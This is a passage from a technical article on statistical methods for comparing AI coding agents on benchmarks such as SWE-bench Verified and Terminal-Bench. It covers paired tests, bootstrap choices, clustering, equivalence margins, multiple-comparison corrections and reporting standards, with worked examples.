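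Even with one run of each agent, the paired interval covers random variation between runs as well as in the choice of tasks, because the variance of single-run differences contains both parts, as Wang shows. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is therefore too pessimistic in stating that its paired tests of single SWE-bench submissions omit variation between runs. The tests miss only what affects a whole run at once, such as an outage. For a claim about these 500 tasks alone, the interval is wider than necessary, as NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* points out for single scores.

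### McNemar's test

In 1947 the statistician McNemar noted that only the disagreements show whether two paired proportions differ. If A and B are equally good, each of the 65 disagreements is like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 65 tosses split at least as unevenly as 40 to 25, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(65,40) + C(65,41) + … + C(65,65)] / 2⁶⁵ ≈ 0.08,

where C(65,40) is the number of ways to choose 40 of the 65.

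The 435 tasks on which the agents agree don't appear in the formula. Removing them would raise the gap from 3 points to 23 without changing the p-value. Liu and colleagues similarly rescored the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified using only the 209 tasks that divided the top 20. The spread of scores rose from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but no gap between neighbouring entries became significant.

This exact version of the test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. In 88% of them the rate was below 3%, when it should be close to 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in those scenarios. Here the mid-p value is 0.082 − 0.018 = 0.064,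 so neither version is significant at the 5% level. With a split of 40 to 24, however, the exact p-value would be 0.060 and the mid-p value 0.046. The evaluator should choose the version before seeing the results.

The same applies to one-sided tests. Kübler and colleagues use one because they only want to know whether compression made a model worse. A one-sided test of A's lead would give p = 0.04, half the two-sided value. But an evaluator who picks the direction after seeing who is ahead will find a false winner 10% of the time.

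The three-point lead is the best single estimate from these runs, but the runs are also compatible with a lead of six points and, barely, with no lead. The evaluator can report that A scored three points higher, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.2, but cannot claim either that A beats B or that the two are equally good.

### The bootstrap with several runs

When each agent has made several runs, the evaluator can compute the interval with a bootstrap that resamples tasks:

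1. Average each agent's trials within each task. An agent that passes three of five trials gets 0.6.
2. Subtract B's average from A's, which leaves one difference per task.
3. Draw 500 tasks at random from the 500, with replacement. Some tasks will appear several times and about 37% not at all.
4. Average the differences of the drawn tasks and save the result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times.
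6. Sort the saved averages. The values 2.5% from the bottom and 2.5% from the top are the limits of the 95% interval.

Each draw of a task includes all of its trials by both agents. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) follows the same rule for tasks that produce several measurements each. *SHERLOC* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap on SWE-bench Verified to test whether a diagnosis of the bug's location helps an agent. The diagnosis added 8.0 points (interval 3.8 to 12.2) for Qwen3-Coder-Next in the SWE-Agent harness.

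When each agent is run once, the bootstrap adds little. Wang shows that it gives practically the same answer as the variance formula and the sign test, which is the same as McNemar's test. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages. The bootstrap is more useful for outcomes without a simple variance formula, such as the difference in cost per solved task.

Averaging each task's trials before comparing the models can make a gap much easier to detect. In Wang's comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, an unpaired bootstrap did not detect a difference. With pairing, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, and it rose to 3.5 after each task's results were averaged over five successive saved versions of each model.

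The evaluator should not also resample the trials within each drawn task. The task averages already include the random variation between runs, so resampling the trials would count most of it twice. With five runs and the variances used to plan the sample size (W = 0.225 and D = 0.03), the interval would be about 22% too wide.

### Why single trials are the wrong unit

The opposite mistake is to resample single trials as if each were a separate task. In this invented example, two agents attempt eight tasks ten times each.

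| Task | A passes | B passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | +0.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A passes 50 of its 80 trials and B passes 36, a gap of 17.5 percentage points. Resampling the eight tasks gives an interval from about −15 to +50. If the evaluator instead pairs each of A's trials with one of B's on the same task and resamples the 80 pairs, the interval runs from about +3 to +32, and A appears clearly better.

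The narrow interval is wrong for any claim beyond these eight tasks. A's lead comes from tasks 2, 5 and 7, while task 4 strongly favours the other agent. More trials on these tasks would not show how common each kind of task is.

### When to resample runs

If the claim covers only the tasks in the test, the evaluator should keep every task in every sample and resample only the trials within each task, separately for each agent.

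Suppose A and B each attempt the 500 tasks five times, the gap stays at three points, W is 0.10 and D is 0.03. Resampling tasks gives an interval from 1.0 to 5.0 points, which applies to similar tasks in general. Keeping the tasks fixed gives an interval from about 1.8 to 4.2 points, which applies only to these 500. Both are correct, and the evaluator should report the one that fits the claim. Wang criticises the intervals published with Terminal-Bench because they include only variation between runs, although most readers want to know about command-line work in general.

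Resampling trials works poorly with few runs because resampled trials vary less than real ones by a factor of √((m − 1)/m), where m is the number of runs. The interval is about 18% too narrow with three runs and has zero width with one. A better standard error is √(W/(nm)), with W estimated from the flips. If an outage or similar fault affected whole runs, the trials within a run are not independent, and the evaluator should compare the run scores with a t-test instead.

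### When to resample repositories

Tasks from one repository share code, conventions and often a type of bug. If A is particularly good with Django, it will gain on many Django tasks at once, and treating those tasks as independent makes the interval too narrow. This problem arises only when the gap between the agents varies between repositories, since difficulty shared by both agents cancels in the difference.

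Miller gives a clustered standard error for this case. In each repository, the evaluator subtracts the overall gap from every task's difference and adds up the results to get a total S. The standard error is then

√(S₁² + S₂² + …)/n.

Suppose 230 of the 500 tasks come from Django, and A leads by 18 tasks there but trails by three on the rest. Django's total is 18 − 0.03 × 230 = 11.1. That alone makes the standard error at least 11.1/500, or 2.2 points, instead of 1.6, so the interval is at least as wide as −1.4 to 7.4.

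The bootstrap version draws whole repositories with replacement, taking all the tasks from each one drawn. This works well with many repositories of similar size, but SWE-bench Verified has only 12. Brand and Denain report that the five largest supply over 80% of the tasks and the five smallest about 8%. Django alone has nearly half. If an evaluator drew 12 repositories this way, Django would be missing from 35% of the samples and appear at least twice in 26%, so the interval would depend mostly on how often Django was drawn. Because Django is so dominant, the benchmark gives no more information about the variation between projects than four or five repositories of equal size would.

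No calculation can make up for the missing projects. An evaluator who uses SWE-bench Verified can limit the claim to new issues from these 12 projects and resample tasks within each one. Reporting separate gaps for Django and for the other projects combined also helps. In the example, these would be +7.8 and −1.1 points. A claim about Python projects in general needs tasks from many more repositories.

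### What Agarwal and colleagues introduced

Much of this practice comes from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They ran five reinforcement-learning algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to see what a typical study would have found, since most published results on this benchmark used three or five runs. The medians varied so much between sets that one algorithm, DER, was probably better than a rival with a higher published score.

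The tools they recommended include the following. The stratified bootstrap suits pass-or-fail data best.

- **The stratified bootstrap** resamples runs within each game and keeps the games fixed, like the fixed-task method above. Agarwal and colleagues found its intervals reliable with ten runs but too narrow with three.
- **The interquartile mean** drops the lowest and highest quarter of all scores and averages the rest, so a few extreme games can't dominate the result. It distorts pass-or-fail results. Pass rates of 70% and 67% would become 90% and 84%, and any agent that passes more than 75% of its trials would score 100%.
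- **A performance profile** shows the share of runs that score above each possible level. For single passes and failures it contains only the pass rate. A profile of success rates per task shows more. In the eight-task example, both agents solve seven tasks at least once, but A solves five tasks in at least eight of ten trials and B only three. Agarwal and colleagues warn that profiles of averages are biased, which matters most with few runs.
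- **The probability of improvement** is the chance that one algorithm outscores another on a random task. On the 500 tasks, A does better on 8%, B does better on 5% and they tie on 87%. If ties count as half, the probability is 51.5%, which is just the three-point gap in another form.

The interquartile mean and the profiles are more useful when agents receive continuous scores, such as how much they speed up a program. For pass-or-fail results, the average difference with its interval is enough.

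Agarwal and colleagues also prefer intervals to significance tests because a test reduces the result to yes or no and readers often take "not significant" to mean "no effect".

### When there are few tasks

The formulas with 1.96 rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. The usual 95% interval for a single pass rate contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and even less often with fewer questions.

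The usual formula fails most obviously when the pass rate is at or near 0 or 100%. If an agent passes all 20 tasks, the formula gives 100% ± 0. The Wilson interval, an older alternative for proportions, gives a far more sensible 84% to 100%. The 92.5% figure is an average over all pass rates from 0 to 100%, including these extremes, and the usual formula does better for agents that pass about half their tasks.

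Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior, or how plausible each pass rate is before the test. If the prior is uniform, meaning all pass rates are equally plausible, then after S successes in N tasks the pass rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. The middle 95% is the interval. To compare two agents tested on different tasks, the evaluator draws thousands of values from each agent's distribution and subtracts them in pairs.

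When agents are tested on the same tasks, the method must also account for their tendency to succeed on the same ones. It draws 10,000 combinations of two pass rates and a correlation from the prior, then weights each combination by how well it explains the observed results. In simulations with few tasks, the Bayesian intervals had coverage much closer to 95% than those from the other methods. The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian intervals, because the true pass rates came from the same uniform distribution as the prior. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the true distribution, the Bayesian intervals were generally still at least as good as the usual ones.

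A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that A is better. For the 500 tasks, a uniform prior on the share of disagreements that A wins gives a probability of 97%. This sounds much stronger than p = 0.08, although the data are the same. The uniform prior makes a huge advantage as plausible as a tiny one. An evaluator who expected the agents to be close would get a figure nearer 50%.

Bootstrap intervals can be too narrow when a benchmark is small. In the simulations, this happened even with 10,000 resamples, because resampling cannot add kinds of tasks that the benchmark did not contain. Suppose A and B attempt 20 tasks, A alone passes two, and they agree on the other 18. No resample can put B ahead, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 25 points. But if the agents were equally good, one of them would win both disagreements half the time, so the exact test gives p = 0.5. Even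 the wider interval in the eight-task example was too narrow. A t-interval, which allows for the small number of tasks, runs from about −25 to +60 points.

Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no number of tasks above which the usual formulas are safe. With 500 tasks and 65 disagreements, the methods give nearly the same results. On benchmarks the size of Terminal-Bench, with fewer than 100 tasks, similar agents may disagree on only ten or so, so the evaluator should use the mid-p test and a paired Bayesian interval.

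NIST suggests another kind of model, which estimates each task's difficulty and each system's ability. In tests with 22 language models, it gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it depends on more assumptions about the tasks.

### Showing that no important difference exists

A non-significant gap does not show that two agents are equal. That takes an interval wholly inside a margin chosen in advance, normally the smallest difference that matters. With a margin of three points, the possible conclusions look like this:

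| Interval for A minus B | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.2 to 6.2 | Shows neither a lead nor practical equality |
| 0.4 to 2.6 | A leads, but by too little to matter |
| −1.9 to 2.5 | No difference that matters |
| 3.3 to 8.1 | A leads by enough to matter |

To test whether two agents are equal to within three points, statisticians usually use a 90% interval. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that A is better by three points or more and one to rule out the same for B. If the true gap is exactly three points, this method will wrongly find the agents equal in at most about 5% of studies.

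Two results from *SHERLOC* show why p-values can't establish practical equality. With the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, the diagnosis changed the pass rate by 0.0 points in SWE-Agent and by +1.0 in OpenHands. Both p-values were 1.000 after correction for multiple tests. But the reported intervals correspond to 90% intervals of about −2.9 to +2.9 points for SWE-Agent and −2.0 to +4.0 for OpenHands. With a margin of three points, the SWE-Agent result would have narrowly established practical equality, but the OpenHands result would not have.

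Liu and colleagues set no margin, so they do not call any agents equivalent. Neighbouring entries in their top 30 typically differ by one in the number of tasks solved and have different outcomes on 61 tasks, which gives a 90% interval of about −2.4 to +2.8 points. Such a pair would count as equivalent with a margin of three points but not two, so an evaluator who chose the margin after seeing the interval could get either answer.

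A buyer considering a cheaper agent needs to rule out a difference in only one direction. Suppose B is the cheaper agent in the 500-task example. The 90% interval for A's lead runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, so the buyer can be fairly confident that B is less than six points worse, but not less than three.

Poor measurement makes a false finding of equality more likely. Impossible tasks and scoring errors that affect both agents equally shrink the measured gap, so the interval for a true gap of four points could fall wholly within a three-point margin. A claim of equality therefore needs even more careful checks of the tasks and the scorer than a claim that one agent leads.

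## Ranking several agents, and reporting or judging a claim

The number of pairwise comparisons on a leaderboard grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents make 45 pairs (10 × 9/2). If all ten are equally good and an evaluator tests every pair at the 0.05 threshold, about two pairs (45 × 0.05) will look different by chance on average, and at least one will look different more than 60% of the time. These false differences tend to come in groups, because one lucky agent can seem to beat several others.

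### Correcting for many comparisons

Holm's method keeps the chance of reporting one or more false differences across the whole set to at most 5%. The evaluator sorts the 45 p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with a limit of 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, the next with 0.05/43, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its limit and reports differences only for the pairs before it.

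The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It compares the kth smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/45. The evaluator finds the largest k that meets its limit and reports that pair and every pair with a smaller p-value. This keeps the average share of false differences among the reported ones to 5% or less. (The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways, which pairs of agents satisfy only approximately.)

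In this invented example, seven of the 45 p-values are below 0.05.

| k | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 0.0033 |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 0.0012 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0050 | 0.0012 | 0.0056 |
| 6 | 0.0090 | 0.0013 | 0.0067 |
| 7 | 0.0200 | 0.0013 | 0.0078 |

Without a correction, an evaluator would report seven differences. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves five and Holm leaves two. Holm is better when a single false claim would do damage, and Benjamini–Hochberg is better when the evaluator wants to find pairs worth testing again.

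As Huang (2026) points out in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, a comparison that the evaluator named before seeing any results needs no correction for multiple comparisons. But a company that looks at a finished leaderboard and then announces that its agent beats the one below has chosen that pair from all the possible pairs, so it should correct for all of them.

### What the corrections leave on real leaderboards

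Liu and colleagues tested all 435 pairs among the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They found 194 significant differences without a correction and 41 with Holm's correction. Chance alone would produce about 22 if all 30 entries were equally good, so most of the 194 are probably real, but the uncorrected tests can't show which ones. No entry differed significantly from any of the five entries below it. On the full set of 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly, so the test can detect differences when the agents' scores are far enough apart.

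Huang examined the 45 pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, giving each of the 12 repositories equal weight. A lead counted if its interval excluded zero and the gap was at least two points. Five pairs met this standard, one pair's result depended too much on how the repositories were weighted, and 39 remained unresolved. When Huang widened the intervals to cover all 45 pairs at once, none excluded zero. Equal weighting makes leads hard to establish because a repository with only a few tasks counts as much as Django and adds a lot of noise.

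The August 2026 analysis of Terminal-Bench trials also compared all 325 pairs of 26 agents on version 2.0, resampling whole tasks and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It found no significant difference for 24 of the 25 pairs of agents next to each other in the ranking, and for 23% of all pairs. The analysis calls these pairs "statistically equivalent", but failing to find a difference doesn't show that two agents are equivalent. It did find differences for the other 77%, about 250 pairs, though up to about 12 of those differences may not be real.

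Coming first repeatedly doesn't establish that an agent is the best either. In *Terminal Agents* (2026), the harness SWE-agent had the highest score in all four combinations of two benchmarks and two models, but only four of the 12 comparisons between harnesses were significant after Holm's correction. SWE-agent was significantly better than mini-SWE-agent on one benchmark and OpenHands on the other.

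### Intervals for ranks

An interval can show how uncertain an agent's rank is. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build one from the corrected pairwise tests. An agent's best possible rank is one plus the number of agents that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of agents minus the number significantly worse. If there are ten agents, and one is significantly better than A and three are significantly worse, A's rank is from 2 to 7. The tests can include a margin so that, for example, a gap of less than two points never affects a rank.

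The choice of unit matters as much when ranking several agents as it does when comparing two. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated every answer to the knowledge test MMLU as independent, they could give each of 15 models a single clear rank. When they treated the test's 57 subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped and any of three models could have been fourth.

A simpler method resamples the tasks, ranks the agents again each time and takes the middle 95% of each agent's ranks as its interval. It fails when agents are tied, because a chance lead reappears in most resamples. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), these intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when there were ties, compared with 98% for intervals from corrected tests.

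Some leaderboards group agents into tiers instead. Liu and colleagues start a new tier whenever an entry differs significantly from the first entry in the current one. This gave three tiers, of 8, 12 and 10 entries, without a correction for multiple comparisons, and two, of 19 and 11, with Holm's correction. Agents in the same tier are not necessarily equal, and the last agent in one tier may not differ significantly from the first in the next.

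People also check leaderboards while results are still coming in, which raises the error rate, as it does when comparing two agents. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models on 2,000 questions and checked their rank intervals 200 times along the way. With ordinary tests and Holm's correction, 30 to 51% of the simulations produced at least one false statement, compared with under 4% for a single planned look. With their own method, which allows for continuous checking, 1.6% did.

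### The best of several runs

Choosing an agent's best run inflates its score through luck. If the runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the typical value Bjarnason and colleagues found, the highest score exceeds the agent's true average by the following amounts.

| Runs made | Average excess of the best run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |

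If a company reports the best of five runs and tests a rival once, its agent will come out ahead five times in six even when the two are equally good. A confidence interval computed from the best run doesn't reveal this, because it is calculated as if that run had not been picked for its score. Trying five prompts or reasoning levels and keeping the best score has the same effect, and part of the gain will disappear on new tasks.

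The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even if every entrant reports honestly. Among ten equally good agents with one run each, the leader's score will on average be 2.3 points too high and about 0.8 points above the runner-up's. To get a fair estimate, the evaluator should rerun the leading agents and report only the new runs.

### Scoring rules that change the order

The same patches can produce different rankings of agents depending on how a benchmark combines their results into a score. Chen and colleagues compared eight agents that appear on the leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency. The two leaderboards ordered 9 of the 28 pairs of agents differently. GPT-5 was seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

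GSO counts a task as solved if the agent's patch is correct and makes the program at least as fast as the developers' patch does. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up on each task by the developers' speed-up to get a ratio rᵢ, and scores the agent by the harmonic mean of the N ratios:

N / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N).

A task on which the agent matches the developers adds 1 to the sum in the denominator. Ratios below 0.001 count as 0.001, so the worst possible result adds 1,000, twice as much as matching the developers on all 498 tasks. Each agent's ten worst tasks made up 59 to 83% of its sum. Claude Opus 4.5 had a ratio of 0.00134 on one task, which contributed about a third of its sum. If it had matched the developers on that task, its score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.34.

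When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's scoring rule to both sets of results, the number of pairs in a different order fell from nine to six. With SWE-fficiency's rule, it rose to 11. The scoring rule therefore explains part of the disagreement, and the different tasks and random variation probably explain much of the rest. Raising SWE-fficiency's minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5 reversed 8 of the 28 pairs on that leaderboard. A heavy penalty for slow or broken patches may suit some buyers, but the evaluator should choose it before seeing which agent it favours.

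### An index with eight versions in seven months

Composite scores also require choosing how much weight to give each benchmark. For example, the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, is the plain average of three benchmarks, with three attempts at each task (*Coding Agent Index Methodology*, version 2.1, November 2026).

| Component | Tasks | Scoring of each attempt |
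|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 (changes to real projects) | 132 | 0 if an essential check fails, otherwise 70 to 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 (command-line work) | 66 | Pass or fail |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA (questions about code) | 124 | Pass only if the answer meets every criterion |

Because the benchmarks have equal weight, a Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much as a FrontierCode task. If the variances from the sample-size section (W = 0.225 and D = 0.03) apply to all three components, a gap between two agents on the index has an interval of about ±3.7 points. The 322 tasks and 966 attempts per agent are still too few to rank agents two or three points apart.

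The first version appeared in May 2026, and Artificial Analysis has since replaced or rescored all of its components. In July, for example, the company stopped giving partial credit on SWE-Atlas-QnA, so an answer that meets nine of ten criteria now earns nothing instead of most of the credit. The company publishes the full history of these changes and warns on its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page that scores are best compared within the current set of components. It adds that a higher score does not make an agent best for every workflow. Anyone claiming that an agent leads the index should therefore give the index version and the scores on each component.

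### What published experiments leave out

Readers can make few of these checks if a report omits the details. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) examined 325 experiments with coding agents in 146 peer-reviewed papers from 2025 and 2026. Only 15 experiments gave the exact version of every harness, five gave the dates they were run, and 93 (29%) reported how much repeated sessions varied.

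Of the 226 experiments that compared harnesses or their settings, 35 never changed the harness alone, so nobody can tell whether the harness caused the difference. In many of the remaining 191, some comparisons also changed the model or the tasks, which is less serious because at least one comparison isolated the harness.

Language models did most of the reading for the survey. Two of them, working separately, disagreed on 8.5% of the answers, and they may also have made some of the same mistakes, which would not show up as disagreements. They read only the papers, so some versions missing from the papers may be in the linked code. Neither problem could plausibly turn 15 out of 325 into a majority.

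### A minimum report

The table lists what a reader needs to judge a comparison. The last column shows how many of the 325 experiments included the closest item that Baltes and Treude counted.

| Item | What to state | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Model, harness or product; kind of tasks; main outcome; smallest difference that matters | Not counted |
| Model | Dated version, provider and reasoning setting | 238 (every model's version) |
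| Harness | Exact release and any changed settings | 15 (every exact version) |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, excluded tasks, audit and contamination checks | 309 (task set); 49 (contamination) |
| Environment | Dates, container images, time and memory limits | 5 (dates) |
| Permissions | Network access, tools and budgets | 78 (tools) |
| Scoring | Scorer, its owner, and the treatment of cheating and failed infrastructure | Not counted |
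| Runs | Number planned and made, every score, and run variation | 93 (variation) |
| Difference | Gap, interval, method and number of comparisons | Not counted |
| Cost | Money and tokens per task for each agent | 165 (cost of a session) |
| Records | Patches, test results and full logs of every trial | 31 (logs) |

Most of this takes a line or two. The records take more space, but readers need them to calculate a paired interval.

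### Three ways to word one claim

In June 2026, the Terminal-Bench leaderboard for version 2.1 had Codex with GPT-5.5 in first place. These are three of its 13 entries.

| Agent | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 1 May | 83.4% ± 2.2 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 17 June | 83.1% ± 2.0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 29 May | 78.9% ± 2.5 |

The claim is unusually well documented. The leaderboard lists the model, harness, benchmark version and date, and gives the command to repeat the test with five trials per task. Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark, also has public job records that show exact harness versions, errors, tokens and costs. In one record, Codex 0.125.0 solved a statistics task in all five trials for $13.73, while Claude Code 2.1.123 with Opus 4.7 solved it in three of five for $4.60.

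The leaderboard has no column for the harness version or the reasoning setting, and it gives a separate margin for each agent rather than an interval for the difference between them. The two leading entries are also almost seven weeks apart, so the providers' conditions may have changed. The scoring is also open to question, because Artificial Analysis reports that Terminal-Bench uses Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 5 to check for cheating, and both are made by the developer of one of the competing agents.

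Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* describes the margin on version 4.0 of the benchmark as reflecting variation between runs. If the margins on version 2.1 are of the same kind, they must be 95% margins, not standard errors. With 445 trials, a standard error of 2.2 points would imply a within-task variance of 445 × 0.022², or 0.215, but at a pass rate of 83.4% the variance can't exceed 0.834 × 0.166, or 0.138.

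Combining two agents' margins gives an interval for the gap between them on these 89 tasks. For the top two agents it is 0.3 ± √(2.2² + 2.0²), or −2.7 to 3.3 points. An interval for similar tasks in general must also include D/89, and the table is based on an assumed D of 0.03.

| Wording | Codex over Claude Code with Fable 5 | Codex over Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead in these runs | Yes, by 0.3 points | Yes, by 4.5 points |
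| Ahead on this benchmark | Not shown (−2.7 to 3.3) | Supported (1.2 to 7.8) |
| Better at this kind of work | Not shown (−4.4 to 5.0) | Not shown (−0.4 to 9.4) |

The top two scores correspond to 371 and 370 successes in 445 trials each, so first place depended on one trial. The evidence supports the claim "Codex with GPT-5.5 scored highest in these runs", but no stronger claim about how it compares with Fable 5.

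Codex with GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 with a p-value of about 0.008. This is good evidence that Codex does better on these 89 tasks, provided that the conditions were equal and the reader chose this pair before seeing the results. If the reader instead picked the pair from the leaderboard's 78 pairs because the gap looked large, Holm's limit would start at 0.05/78, or about 0.0006. In either case, a claim about command-line work in general would need more tasks.

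None of this supports a claim that GPT-5.5 is the better model. In Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness, Fable 5 scored 80.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.2%. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists OpenAI's own figure of 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on version 2.1, but puts the model at only 81 to 83% in the harness Anthropic used for its models. The lead that appears when comparing each company's best number narrows or reverses in a shared harness.

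Newer claims have the same weaknesses. In October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra second with 87.27%, both in Terminus 2. These scores match 234 and 233 successes in 267 trials, so this lead is also a difference of one trial.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private company projects instead of public code, and ranks Fable 5.1 in Claude Code first with 38.8%. Its 640 trials cover eight configurations but only ten tasks. Under the variances assumed above, ten tasks with eight trials each would reliably detect only differences of at least about 21 points between configurations in company programming generally.
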